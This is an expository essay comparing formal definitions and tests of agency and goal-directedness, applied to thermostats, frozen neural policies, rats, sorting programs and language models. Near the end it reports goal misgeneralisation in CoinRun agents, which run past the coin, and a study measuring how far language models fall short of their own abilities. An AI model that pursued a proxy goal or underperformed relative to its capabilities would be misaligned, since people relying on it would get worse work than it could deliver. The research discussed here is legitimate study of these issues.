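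Roger Conant and Ross Ashby presented their good regulator theorem in 1970 with a more general claim, that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that the proof covers only regulators that are not unnecessarily complex. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that it shows only that, under strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its surroundings as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy. Although people often cite the theorem as evidence of rich inner models, Conant and Ashby interpret this deterministic policy as the model, and it could be one that takes the same action in every state.

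Virgo and colleagues offer a replacement in which an observer first decides which states count as good. The device is a good regulator if the good states contain a set of combined states of the device and its surroundings that the system never leaves once inside. The observer can then interpret each state of the device as a belief that the surroundings are in one of the states paired with it in this set. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs always change consistently with what the device senses.

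When it is 5 °C outside, the temperature in the model house cycles through 18.4, 20.1, 21.6 and 19.9 °C. The heating is on at the first two temperatures and off at the other two. An observer who counts 18 to 22 °C as good can therefore say that the thermostat believes the house is at 18.4 or 20.1 °C when the heating is on, and at 21.6 or 19.9 °C when it is off.

The theorem also applies to a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so its "belief" never changes, and Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial. A detective who eliminates suspects one by one is at the other extreme, and the thermostat, with its two beliefs, is much closer to the doorstop. The theorem cannot establish that a device has a goal, because the observer has to supply the goal before applying it.

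### Agents that can meet many goals

Richens and colleagues start from a more demanding kind of competence. They consider an agent that receives a goal as part of its input, such as "reach the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher". A goal can have several steps in order, and it can offer alternatives. The number of steps is its depth. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
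- The probabilities with which actions lead to new states do not change over time.
- The agent observes the full state, and its policy is deterministic.
- For every goal up to depth n, where n is more than 1, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Under these assumptions, anyone who can query the policy can estimate the probability P that a given action leads from one given state to another. The error is at most

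√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For example, if P is 0.7, δ is 0.1 and n is 101, the estimate is within about 0.07 of the truth. The more steps the agent can handle, the more accurate the estimate becomes.

In the proof, the agent faces a series of bets. For example, a robot might push a sticky door ten times, with a 70% chance of opening it each time. The robot bets on getting either at most r openings or more than r, and its first action shows which bet it chose. If r is 6, a perfect robot bets on more than 6 openings, which is about 65% likely. If r is 7, it bets on at most 7, which is about 62% likely. An observer who sees it switch at 7 out of 10 can infer that the door opens about 70% of the time. By repeating this for every state and action, the observer can reconstruct how the whole environment works.

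Since the observer needs only the policy, the policy must contain this information. This holds whether people wrote the policy, training produced it or somebody stored it in an enormous table. Richens and colleagues stress that they prove only that the policy encodes a model. A mechanistic account would also have to show that the agent uses the model to plan. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) examines what an agent's memory, rather than its policy, must contain about past events.

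Determinism matters little to the result. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proved a version of it for agents that choose partly at random, as long as δ is below ½. The limit is needed because an agent that settled every bet by tossing a coin would still do at least half as well as the best agent, and its choices would reveal nothing. Below that limit, the agent's model can still be estimated from its choices, though randomness makes the estimate less precise. Cifuentes also extended the result to agents that cannot observe the full state, but only for goals defined by the true state of the world, which such an agent might achieve without being able to tell.

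The demand for competence at every goal is hard to meet. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that real agents know some parts of their environment and not others, and that one poorly understood transition can invalidate a worst-case guarantee even if it hardly ever matters. An experiment by Richens and colleagues suggests that the approach can tolerate some gaps. They trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of them, yet the researchers still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. This result is encouraging, but the environment was very small.

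The theorem does not apply to a thermostat, which lacks this range of competence. Its owner can choose a temperature with the dial, but cannot set it to warm the house, let it cool and then warm it again, because it only reacts to the current reading. Richens and colleagues also prove that even an agent that is perfect at every goal it can achieve in one step need not contain a model. Such an agent must pick the action most likely to work, but it needs no estimate of how likely that action is to work.

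The thermostat's own list is another example. Its 802 responses are identical whether the heater adds 3 or 4 °C per step and whether the house loses a tenth or a fifth of the temperature difference, so nobody could recover those numbers from the list. The same holds for the small network trained to replace the thermostat, if it has learned only two thresholds. It would not hold for a hand-written planner that could reliably carry out long sequences of instructions.

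## Formal tests of agency applied to a thermostat and a trained policy

The theorem of Richens and colleagues does not apply to a thermostat, but other researchers have proposed definitions of agency that can be applied to anything with inputs and outputs. We can therefore apply each definition to the 19/21 °C thermostat and to the frozen network that switches the boiler exactly as the thermostat does.

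### Devices and agents

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. An observer records what goes into a system and what comes out, and tries to predict the outputs in two ways. A device description states directly how the system responds to its inputs. An agent description names something the system is trying to achieve and predicts that it will usually take the best action for achieving it. If the observer starts out thinking the two kinds equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

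P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

A is the probability that agent descriptions, taken together, assigned to the behaviour before it happened. D is the same probability for device descriptions. In the most general version, a description n bits long has weight 2<sup>−n</sup>, so shorter descriptions count more.

Orseau and colleagues put the thermostat on a "knife edge", because the rule "heat when it is too cold" and the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. Watching for longer would not help much, because if the rule and the goal both predict every switch, only their lengths matter. If the goal takes three more bits to write down than the rule, it gets one eighth of the rule's weight, and the probability of agency stays at 1/9 however long the observer watches.

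They contrast this with the policy network of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program. The network goes straight from a board position to a move, without looking ahead, so it is as reactive as a thermostat. But a device description of it would be mostly a huge list of weights, whereas "it wants to win at the game of go" is short. The network that replaced the thermostat has weights too, but they don't affect the result, because the formula uses only behaviour and the shortest description of this network's behaviour is the thermostat's rule.

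Orseau and colleagues discussed these examples informally and did their calculations in a grid world, where a triangle moves among walls and four coloured balloons. Their devices sense only what is directly in front of them and remember only their last move, so a device can face 24 situations and follow any of 4<sup>24</sup> rules. Their agents know the map and have the goal of reaching one of the balloons. Both devices and agents sometimes make mistakes. The scores below are −ln D and −ln A, so a lower score means a better prediction.

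| Path of the triangle | Device score | Agent score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Towards one balloon, then another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| At random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device (92%) |

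The clumsy path to the blue balloon is better evidence of agency than the direct path to the magenta one. The odds in favour of an agent are about 98,000 to 1 for the blue balloon and 940 to 1 for the magenta one. They are higher for the blue balloon because it is hard to reach and the longer path gives more behaviour to predict.

Some verdicts depend on which descriptions the observer allows. The observer could describe the triangle that turns at walls as wanting to avoid them, but that was not one of the four goals. The triangle that changes its target counts as an agent only if agents may switch goals, since otherwise its agent score is 92.14. Neither kind of description fits the random path. Giving each of the four moves a probability of one quarter would have scored 138.6, better than both, but the formula compares only those two kinds of description.

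The general version also has a problem. If the device descriptions include every possible program, one of them is a planner with a goal written into it, so describing an agent as a device never takes more than a fixed number of extra bits. Orseau and colleagues suggest reducing this problem by also penalising descriptions that take a long time to run.

### The altered heater

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this approach looks only at what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is perfectly suited to stopping the water, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. They also point out that when a system has very few possible behaviours, describing its behaviour in terms of a goal is never shorter than stating it directly. They propose instead that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions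 affected the world differently.

Their main example is a mouse on a patch of ice with a square on either side. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, and the mouse slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. An experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, lets the mouse find this out over many trials, and checks whether it now goes left. Two further checks show what the mouse is after:

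- If the experimenter makes its choice of direction irrelevant to where it ends up, and it stops responding to changes in the cheese, it was responding because of what its choice led to.
- If the experimenter makes its position irrelevant to getting cheese, and it stops caring how slippery the ice is, then it wanted the position only as a means to the cheese.

Kenton and colleagues proved that, under five assumptions, a procedure built from such checks correctly identifies every decision and goal in a system. One assumption is that each agent always responds optimally, so the proof covers only ideal agents, not real ones such as mice.

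Kenton and colleagues then apply the definition to a thermostat by altering the heater so that it cools the room. In the model house, this changes the heater's effect from +3 °C per step to −3 °C. On a 5 °C day, the 19/21 °C thermostat switches the heater on when the house drops below 19 °C, and the heater stays on while the temperature falls towards −25 °C. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so by this definition it is not an agent. They say that, in general, a policy learned by trial and error is not an agent either, because it is frozen after training. The network that replaced the thermostat could not detect the change, since it has no earlier temperature reading to compare with the current one.

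Both devices pass if the test includes the process that created them. Designers who knew that the heater cooled the room would have built a different thermostat, and training with the altered heater would have produced a different network. Kenton and colleagues consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. But this wider test excludes very little. Even a doorstop passes if its maker is included, because the maker would have cut a different wedge for a different door. A pass may usefully show that someone or something would adapt, but it doesn't show that the device itself would.

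A running device can pass without any training. A programmer could add a rule to the thermostat that swaps the two thresholds if the house gets colder while the heater is on, so that the heater comes on above 21 °C and goes off below 19 °C. A very cold night could trigger the swap by mistake. In milder weather, though, the device would stop chilling the house after failing once to warm it, and on a 35 °C day it would use the altered heater to hold the house near 20 °C. The device would still be deterministic, and a person would have written every line of its code.

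### Frozen models that adapt within a run

Some trained systems adapt much as the thermostat with the extra rule does. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a language model that works on a coding task by searching documentation, running code and reading the errors. The paper defines such a system as one whose weights stay fixed while its choices depend on a growing transcript of its actions and their results. *Zeva* (2026) applies the same idea to robots. The robot stores what it saw, what it did and what changed as a result, and its frozen policy uses these records on the next attempt. According to *RL + Transformer = A General-Purpose Problem Solver* (2025), models trained to learn in this way kept performing well when their environment changed, because they gave more weight to recent events than to old ones.

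A frozen model might well cope with an altered heater, but whether it then counts as an agent depends on what we call its policy. In the framework of Kenton and colleagues, the experimenter's change lasts for many episodes, and the policy is whatever the system does once it has finished learning from them. If each attempt at a task is an episode, the model behaves differently in later episodes and passes the test. If the whole run is a single episode, the policy is the fixed mapping from transcripts to actions. Altering the heater doesn't change that mapping, so the model fails.

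*In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey of this research, favours the more generous reading, counting a system as adapting if it uses its history to choose better actions, even though its weights never change. By that standard, "frozen" is a poor guide to whether a learned policy can adapt. The same is true of the thermostat with the swapping rule, whose program stays fixed while the bit of memory that records which way round the thresholds are changes.

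In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues treat adaptation as a matter of degree and timescale. A person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may take many generations to grow thicker fur. We could then ask how quickly each system recovers from the altered heater, and how many other changes it could recover from. The ordinary thermostat recovers when someone replaces it, and the one with the extra rule recovers within a few minutes.

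### How well does a goal predict the choices?

A thermostat can fail the altered-heater test and still get full marks on a different measure. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given utility function than by guessing at random. For a single choice among n actions, the score is

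max over β of E[ln p<sub>β</sub>(action) − ln(1/n)]

Here E is the average over the system's actual choices, and p<sub>β</sub> is the observer's prediction, which gives each action a probability proportional to exp(β × its expected utility). The number β represents how reliably the system pursues the utility. At β = 0 all actions are predicted to be equally likely, and as β grows the predicted probability of the best action approaches 1. The observer uses whichever β predicts best, so a system can be goal-directed without being good at reaching its goal.

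In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and gets a utility of +1 for reaching it and −1 for missing it. Suppose it goes the right way 80% of the time. The best value of β is ln 2, which gives the correct direction a probability of 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8. The average log probability is then

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50

Random guessing between two directions gives ln ½ = −0.69, so the mouse scores −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19. A mouse that always goes the right way is perfectly predictable, so it scores 0 + 0.69 = 0.69, while one that chooses at random scores 0.

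The same arithmetic works for a thermostat that senses only "cold" (below 20 °C) or "warm" and can turn the heating on or off. It gets +1 for heating when it is cold or not heating when it is warm, and −1 otherwise. If it always makes the choice that earns +1, it scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. If a random number generator reverses one choice in a hundred, the score drops to 0.64, and if it reverses one in five, to 0.19. A network with the same policy would get the same score in each case.

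A system can be deterministic and still miss the top score, as the 19/21 °C thermostat shows. In the model house, when it is 5 °C outside, the thermostat is still heating at 20.1 °C and still off at 19.9 °C, so half of its choices count as wrong and it scores 0. This happens because the utility function ignores the wear caused by switching. If the function instead deducts the squared distance of the next temperature from 20 °C, plus half a point for each switch, every choice the thermostat makes in that cycle is the best available, and it scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues deal with unknown goals by trying a whole class of utility functions and keeping the highest score.

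In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) describe a system by combining a goal with the surroundings that the system supposedly believes it is in. They proved that every system is optimal under some description of this kind, though perhaps a trivial one. But a policy can be the only optimal one under such a description if and only if it is deterministic. If tossing a coin between two actions is as good as anything else, then so is always taking one of them. McGregor and colleagues note that this can fail for systems with limited memory, and the robot vacuum cleaner that cannot tell which square it is on is one such system. For other systems, their result is nearly the reverse of the common view that determinism counts against having goals.

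The maximum score rises with the number of options. A choice among the 361 points of an empty Go board could score up to ln 361 = 5.89, compared with ln 2 = 0.69 for a two-position switch. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence that a system is pursuing the goal rather than acting at random, so a device with one switch can provide only a little evidence per choice.

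One test of the measure used a 4 × 10 grid with a cliff along one edge and a wind that sometimes blows the traveller towards it. The best policy scored 37.8 when the goal was a single square and 16.8 when it was three squares. The score fell because more policies do well on an easier goal, so success is weaker evidence that a policy is pursuing it.

### What the score leaves out

When the heater cools the room, the simple thermostat makes the worst choice every time. It still scores 0.69, with a negative best β, because a system that reliably makes the worst choice is as predictable as one that reliably makes the best. MacDermott and colleagues mention this in a footnote and suggest giving such systems a negative score, here −0.69. With that correction, their measure also detects the altered heater, though as a change of sign and not as a failure to adapt.

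The score also depends on the conditions during observation. The timer that runs a heater at every second step senses nothing. But when it is 5 °C outside, the house settles at 19.2 °C just before each heating step and 20.8 °C just before each step without heating. The timer therefore takes the correct action at every step, and it scores 0.69 for keeping the house near 20 °C. At −5 °C outside, the house stays between 9 and 11 °C, the timer's action is correct only half the time, and its score falls to about 0. To separate real goals from accidental ones, MacDermott and colleagues suggest combining their measure with the deliberate changes to the environment that Kenton and colleagues recommend.

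The score also depends on which outcome the observer chooses. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the goal of taking the actions it takes, so the measure means little unless the observer looks at more distant effects. But MacDermott and colleagues proved that if a system's choices can affect a distant outcome only through a nearer one, the system scores at least as high for the nearer outcome. If a thermostat affects people's comfort only through the room's temperature, its score for some goal about temperature will be at least as high as for any goal about comfort, so the measure can never be evidence that the thermostat's goal is comfort rather than temperature.

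MacDermott and colleagues also criticise the altered-heater approach. Kenton and colleagues have to label some variables as "mechanisms", such as the rule that governs where the cheese appears, but they do not define what makes something a mechanism. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one can draw essentially the same mouse with or without these labels, and that the procedure finds an agent in only one of the drawings.

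### Agency relative to a frame

That disagreement is an example of a wider problem. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that no one can decide whether a system has agency without first making choices that the system itself doesn't settle. They call such a set of choices a reference frame. Following an earlier definition, they say an agent must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal and adapt its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that each of these conditions depends on the frame.

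An observer could draw a thermostat's boundary around only the switch and the thermometer, or include the boiler too. Whether the thermostat is the source of its actions depends on which causes the observer includes in the model, as Kenton and colleagues accept for their own method. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 °C could have the goal of doing so, so the observer needs a principle for ruling out empty goals. The thermostat adapts if any change in its output counts as adapting, but not if only a change in its rule counts. This last choice decides the verdict on a frozen model that learns within a run.

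Two recent papers set conditions for agency that a thermostat fails. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) requires an agent to assess how much a situation matters, whereas a thermostat only compares a temperature with a set-point. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that behaviour is not enough to detect agency, partly because circumstances may stop an agent from doing what it could otherwise do. It contrasts the thermostat, which "merely reacts", with animals and learning systems, which can evaluate alternatives. But a trained network also merely reacts if its weights are frozen and it has learned only two thresholds.

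Abel and colleagues argue philosophically that the choice of frame is arbitrary, and leave a precise definition of frames and a proof to later work. Their examples show that the verdict can change with the frame, but that does not mean every frame suits every purpose. A landlord who wants to know whether the heating will keep working after a faulty repair should draw the boundary around what is in the building, because no designer will be there when that happens. A landlord choosing a supplier might reasonably include the manufacturer, who can send a new thermostat. In a similar example from *Agency from a causal perspective*, a man whose only option in the model is to turn on a sprinkler has no agency in that model once the sprinkler breaks, though he can still walk around his garden.

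### Can anyone measure goals at all?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. Several of their objections to behavioural measures use the mouse. If there is no cheese in the grid, or a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it turns, all strategies are equally good, and a mouse searching hard for cheese looks the same as one wandering about.

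The formula of MacDermott and colleagues gives 0 in these cases because nothing the mouse does can affect whether it gets cheese. That is reasonable if the formula measures evidence, but wrong if it is meant to measure what the mouse wants, as Taylor's example of the melted key suggests. Testing the mouse where there is cheese would help, but the observer would then have to assume that it wants the same thing in both places.

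A harder problem is how specifically to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece, any cheese, something to eat or just something yellow. For the thermostat, the candidates include a room at 20 °C, a sensor at 20 °C and a sensor between 19 and 21 °C. Experiments can rule out some of these. For example, mounting the thermostat above a radiator rules out the first. But for any goal that remains, there is always a slightly more specific one that fits the same evidence.

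Rajcic and Søgaard also think that the existing measures fail when several agents interact. If two mice are after the same cheese, each has to predict what the other will do, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable. This seriously limits attempts to measure goals in a group of interacting trading programs, but it does not affect a thermostat operating alone.

They argue that looking inside a system does not solve the problem, because different mechanisms can pursue the same goal and part of a goal may lie outside the system. For example, a mouse that has learned to look for something yellow is after cheese only because the yellow things around it are cheese. They also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance.

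That result is weaker than their conclusion, because it shows only that one method failed on one kind of network. The networks sorted points into classes and did not act on anything, so it is doubtful that they had goals to detect. The classifiers also took only the raw weights as input, not what the networks computed when run.

Even if Rajcic and Søgaard are right that these measures describe only how well a model fits a system, much of what the tests establish would remain true. The ordinary thermostat would still run an altered heater until the house froze, and the one with the swapping rule would still stop. Anyone who used the same utility function, variables and weather would still calculate the same score. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using such measures as practical tools, provided people state their assumptions and apply the measures only where those assumptions are reasonable.

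Their scepticism would not support the view that rule-following machines lack goals while learned ones may have them. If there is no fact about which systems have goals, there is none about trained networks. None of the three tests depends on whether a person wrote the rules. A test that includes the creation process takes a system's history into account, but its result is the same for the thermostat and the network.

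The table applies the three tests to the systems discussed here. Orseau and colleagues gave the verdicts on the thermostat and AlphaGo in their column, and Kenton and colleagues gave those on thermostats and frozen policies in theirs. The other entries follow from the definitions. The scores are for holding a house near 20 °C, with half a point deducted for each switch.

| System | Orseau and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues, running system alone | The same test with the creation process | MacDermott and colleagues, score per choice |
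|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timer | Device | Not an agent | Agent | 0.69 at 5 °C outside, about 0 at −5 °C |
| 19/21 °C thermostat | Borderline | Not an agent | Agent | 0.69 |
| Frozen network with the same policy | Borderline | Not an agent | Agent | 0.69 |
| Thermostat with the swapping rule | Borderline while the heater works normally | Agent if a run counts as many episodes | Agent | 0.69 |
| AlphaGo's policy network | Agent | Not an agent, in general | Agent | Not applicable |
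| Frozen model that adapts within a run | Depends on how simply a goal predicts it | Agent if a run counts as many episodes | Agent | Depends on its choices |

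## Experiments that change what an action leads to

The altered-heater test shows whether a thermostat would act differently if its actions had different results. Psychologists have asked much the same question about rats since the early 1980s. Their experiments are a good check on the idea that learning gives a system goals, because they test behaviour the rats have learned.

### Goals and habits in rats

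In the standard test, called outcome devaluation, a hungry rat first learns to press a lever for food. The experimenters then make the food unattractive, for example by letting the rat eat some and injecting it with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. They then put the rat back with the lever and count its presses without giving it any food. If the rat was pressing because it expected this food and wanted it, it should immediately press less. If pressing has become a habit that the lever triggers regardless of what follows, the rat should keep pressing. The experimenters withhold the food because the rat could otherwise learn during the test that pressing leads to something unpleasant, which would weaken even a habit.

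In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and also gave them a second food whether or not they pressed. They then used illness to put some rats off the first food and others off the second. Both groups had been ill and had gone off one food, but the rats put off the first food pressed the lever less. As *Investigating habits* explains, a simple link between lever and press contains no information about the food, so putting the rats off the food should not have affected that link.

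Adams then found that rats pressed less after the food was spoiled if they had earned it with 100 presses, but not if they had earned it with 500. According to *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (2011), a long series of studies replicated this effect of overtraining.

However, *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, a 2019 review, notes that in many studies actions did not become habits even after extensive training. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* (2022), rats learned to press a lever for alcohol. Letting them drink alcohol before a test reduced their pressing both after 50 training sessions and after at least 100, with no reliable difference between the two tests. With practice, some rats became more sensitive to this devaluation and others less sensitive.

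Habits can also form quickly. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* (2017), each trial began when a lever slid into the cage. After one session, the 13 rats pressed the lever less if they had just eaten their fill of the reward, but after six sessions, eating their fill no longer reduced their pressing. The arrival of the lever seems to have become a signal that triggered the press.

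Whether pressing becomes a habit also depends on how presses earn food. If food comes after a certain number of presses, pressing faster brings more of it, and rats tend to stay sensitive to its value. Habits form more easily when food becomes available only after some time has passed, and pressing faster gains little. *Ethanol Seeking by Long Evans Rats Is Not Always a Goal-Directed Behavior* (2012) found a difference between two schedules of this kind. The amount of training therefore doesn't reliably show whether a rat's behaviour is goal-directed.

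One rat can show both kinds of behaviour in the same test. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure*, rats that had received amphetamine before training kept pressing the lever after the experimenters had spoiled the food, but they visited the food tray less often than rats whose food was still good. The rats had learned both responses with the same food, but only the tray visits depended on the food's current value. Those visits may not have been fully goal-directed either, since animals also approach places they associate with good food. Still, the pressing shows that a response can be entirely learned without being directed at its outcome.

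### Food that comes anyway

A companion test leaves the food as attractive as before but breaks the link between the action and the food. The experimenters start delivering food just as often when the animal does nothing, so that

P(food | press) = P(food | no press)

An animal that presses in order to get food now has no reason to press, whereas a habit should persist.

In *Resurgence of Responding after Cessation of Response Independent Reinforcement*, Epstein and Skinner (1980) gave trained pigeons food whether or not they pecked, and the pigeons pecked less. When the food stopped, each pigeon began pecking again at nearly 200 pecks a minute, then slowed in later sessions. Epstein and Skinner concluded that free food reduces pecking but does not remove the tendency to peck in other conditions. The return of pecking does not show whether it was goal-directed, because a hungry pigeon has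 good reason to try what used to work, but an old habit could also resurface when the pigeon is no longer busy eating.

### The same tests on a thermostat

If someone turns down a thermostat's dial so that its thresholds move from 19 and 21 °C to 15 and 17 °C, it will immediately stop signalling the boiler to heat an 18 °C room. It will do so even if the boiler is unplugged, so that the thermostat cannot detect any new results of its actions. If the devaluation test is taken literally, the thermostat passes it.

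But to press less when it first returns to the lever, the rat has to combine two things it learned on separate occasions: that pressing brings pellets and that the pellets make it ill. Turning the thermostat's dial directly changes the rule that connects the temperature to the switch, so the thermostat has nothing to combine. Its response shows only that its behaviour depends on one adjustable value. The frozen network that replaced the thermostat has no dial, so it doesn't have even that adjustable value.

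A fairer test would leave the dial alone and make a warm room undesirable, for instance by storing wine in it. Both devices would keep heating, because neither has any information about the wine. A programmer could write a controller that passes this test, with one table listing what each action leads to, another listing how good each outcome is, and a rule that picks the action with the best outcome. If someone lowered the value of a warm room in the second table, the controller would stop heating without any new experience of the boiler. Like the rat, it would combine two separate pieces of information, even though it is deterministic and a person wrote all of it.

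The thermostat fails the companion test. If a timer takes over the boiler and runs it at every second step, whatever the thermostat signals, the model house stays near 10 °C when it is −5 °C outside. The thermostat still signals for heat at every step, although its signals no longer make a difference. This failure is less revealing than a rat's would be, because pressing a lever takes effort and sending a signal takes almost none.

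### Sorting programs with faulty parts

In *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024) put obstacles in the way of very simple deterministic programs, three textbook methods for sorting a list of numbers. Bubble sort, for example, compares neighbouring numbers along the list and swaps them whenever the one on the left is larger. The researchers also rewrote each method so that every number, which they call a cell, moves according to its own copy of the rule. They then made some cells faulty. A faulty cell did not move when its rule required it to, and in some runs the other cells could not move it either.

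Zhang and colleagues use "goal" in a minimal sense, to mean a target state that a system has some ability to reach despite difficulties. The rewritten programs often reached their target state. The rewritten bubble sort averaged no errors over 100 runs with one faulty cell that others could move, and left an average of 2.64 cells out of order with three. All three rewritten methods made fewer errors than the originals.

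The researchers also measured what they call delayed gratification, which means moving away from a goal for a while in order to gain later. They tracked sortedness, the percentage of cells in the right order relative to the cell on their left. Whenever sortedness fell and then rose again, they calculated

D = (rise − fall) / fall

For the rewritten bubble sort, D averaged 0.24 with no faulty cells, 0.29 with one, 0.32 with two and 0.37 with three. For insertion sort, it rose from 1.10 to 1.19, and for selection sort it showed no clear trend. Zhang and colleagues reasoned that random wandering would not increase with more obstacles. They found the result remarkable because the programs contain no instructions for dealing with a faulty cell and never check whether a move has worked.

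Such a score can arise without any obstacle. For example, bubble sort turns 2, 4, 1, 3 into 2, 1, 4, 3 by swapping the 4 and the 1. Sortedness, which always counts the first cell as in order, falls from 75% to 50%. The next two swaps produce 2, 1, 3, 4 and then 1, 2, 3, 4, raising sortedness to 75% and then 100%. The drop of 25 points and later rise of 50 give D = (50 − 25)/25 = 1, although the program only followed its rule.

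The apparent detour also depends on how we measure progress. If we count every pair of numbers in the wrong order, not just neighbours, the total falls from three to two to one to zero. Each of bubble sort's swaps corrects one pair, with or without faulty cells, so by this count it never moves away from its goal. The rise in D with more faulty cells is real, but it is weak evidence that the program gives up an immediate gain for a later one.

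Critics have focused on another result, the clustering of cells that follow the same method. When Zhang and colleagues mixed cells that followed different methods, cells with the same method tended to cluster for part of the run. In a mixture of bubble and selection sort, the share of neighbours with the same method rose from 0.5 to a peak of 0.72. The peak was 0.65 in a control run where the two labels stood for identical methods. In *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?*, the forum user vladiim relays an objection from Brett Hall's podcast that the experiment is no longer about the original program once each cell runs its own rule, and that simple local rules have been known to produce surprising patterns since Conway's Game of Life.

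The point about clustering is fair, and Zhang and colleagues themselves think the clustering may arise because cells with a faster method reach their places first. But it does not explain away delayed gratification, because the original programs showed that too. In *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, Gardner and Baulin (2025) raise a more general objection. Writing about AI, they argue that words such as "beliefs" and "planning" add nothing to a mathematical description of a system and can obscure how it works. *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024) goes further and argues that agency is not a kind of computation at all. If that is right, neither a sorting program nor a trained network is an agent.

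### The agent that ran past the coin

An early test on trained networks used CoinRun, a simple video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues trained agents to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which was the only source of reward and always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Getting the coin and going right had required the same actions during training, so the reward could not determine which of the two the agents would learn.

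The agents may not have ignored the coin entirely. Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would run into an invisible coin by accident, and their agents missed the real coin less often than this predicted. But in *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. That gap might only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Varying the coin's position during training largely solves the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could later find it anywhere in the level.

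Moving the coin shows that an agent is not pursuing the coin, but it doesn't show that the agent's goal is to reach the end of the level. Running right might be a habit, like the lever pressing of an overtrained rat. To find out, researchers would have to change what running right leads to and see whether the agent stops.

### Language models that do less than they can

A system can also fail at a task because it lacks the ability, however strongly it pursues the goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

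(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

A score of 1 means the model did as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

They set language models four tasks with three to five simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall:

- **Information gathering:** build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The model can measure each block as often as it likes, but the readings are inaccurate.
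- **Cognitive effort:** given the exact heights, work out how to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height.
- **Plan and execute:** build those two towers, although a random action replaces one in five of the model's actions and irrelevant text from Wikipedia sometimes appears.
- **Combined:** do the same without being given the heights.

To estimate a model's abilities, Everitt and colleagues tested each part of a task separately. For the first task, they asked the model to find the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that makes errors of the same size but always picks the two blocks that seem tallest. With four blocks, a random pair is 15 cm tall on average and the best pair 17 cm. If the simulated builder averaged 16.8 cm and the model's own towers averaged 16.2 cm, the model would score (16.2 − 15)/(16.8 − 15) = 0.67.

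They tested eight models in March and April 2025: Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most scored below 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and on the tasks that involved measuring, their scores were too close to 1 to be sure they fell short. The models' ranking was similar across the four tasks but did not simply follow ability. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built a specified pair of towers almost perfectly but did no better than the others when they also had to plan the towers.

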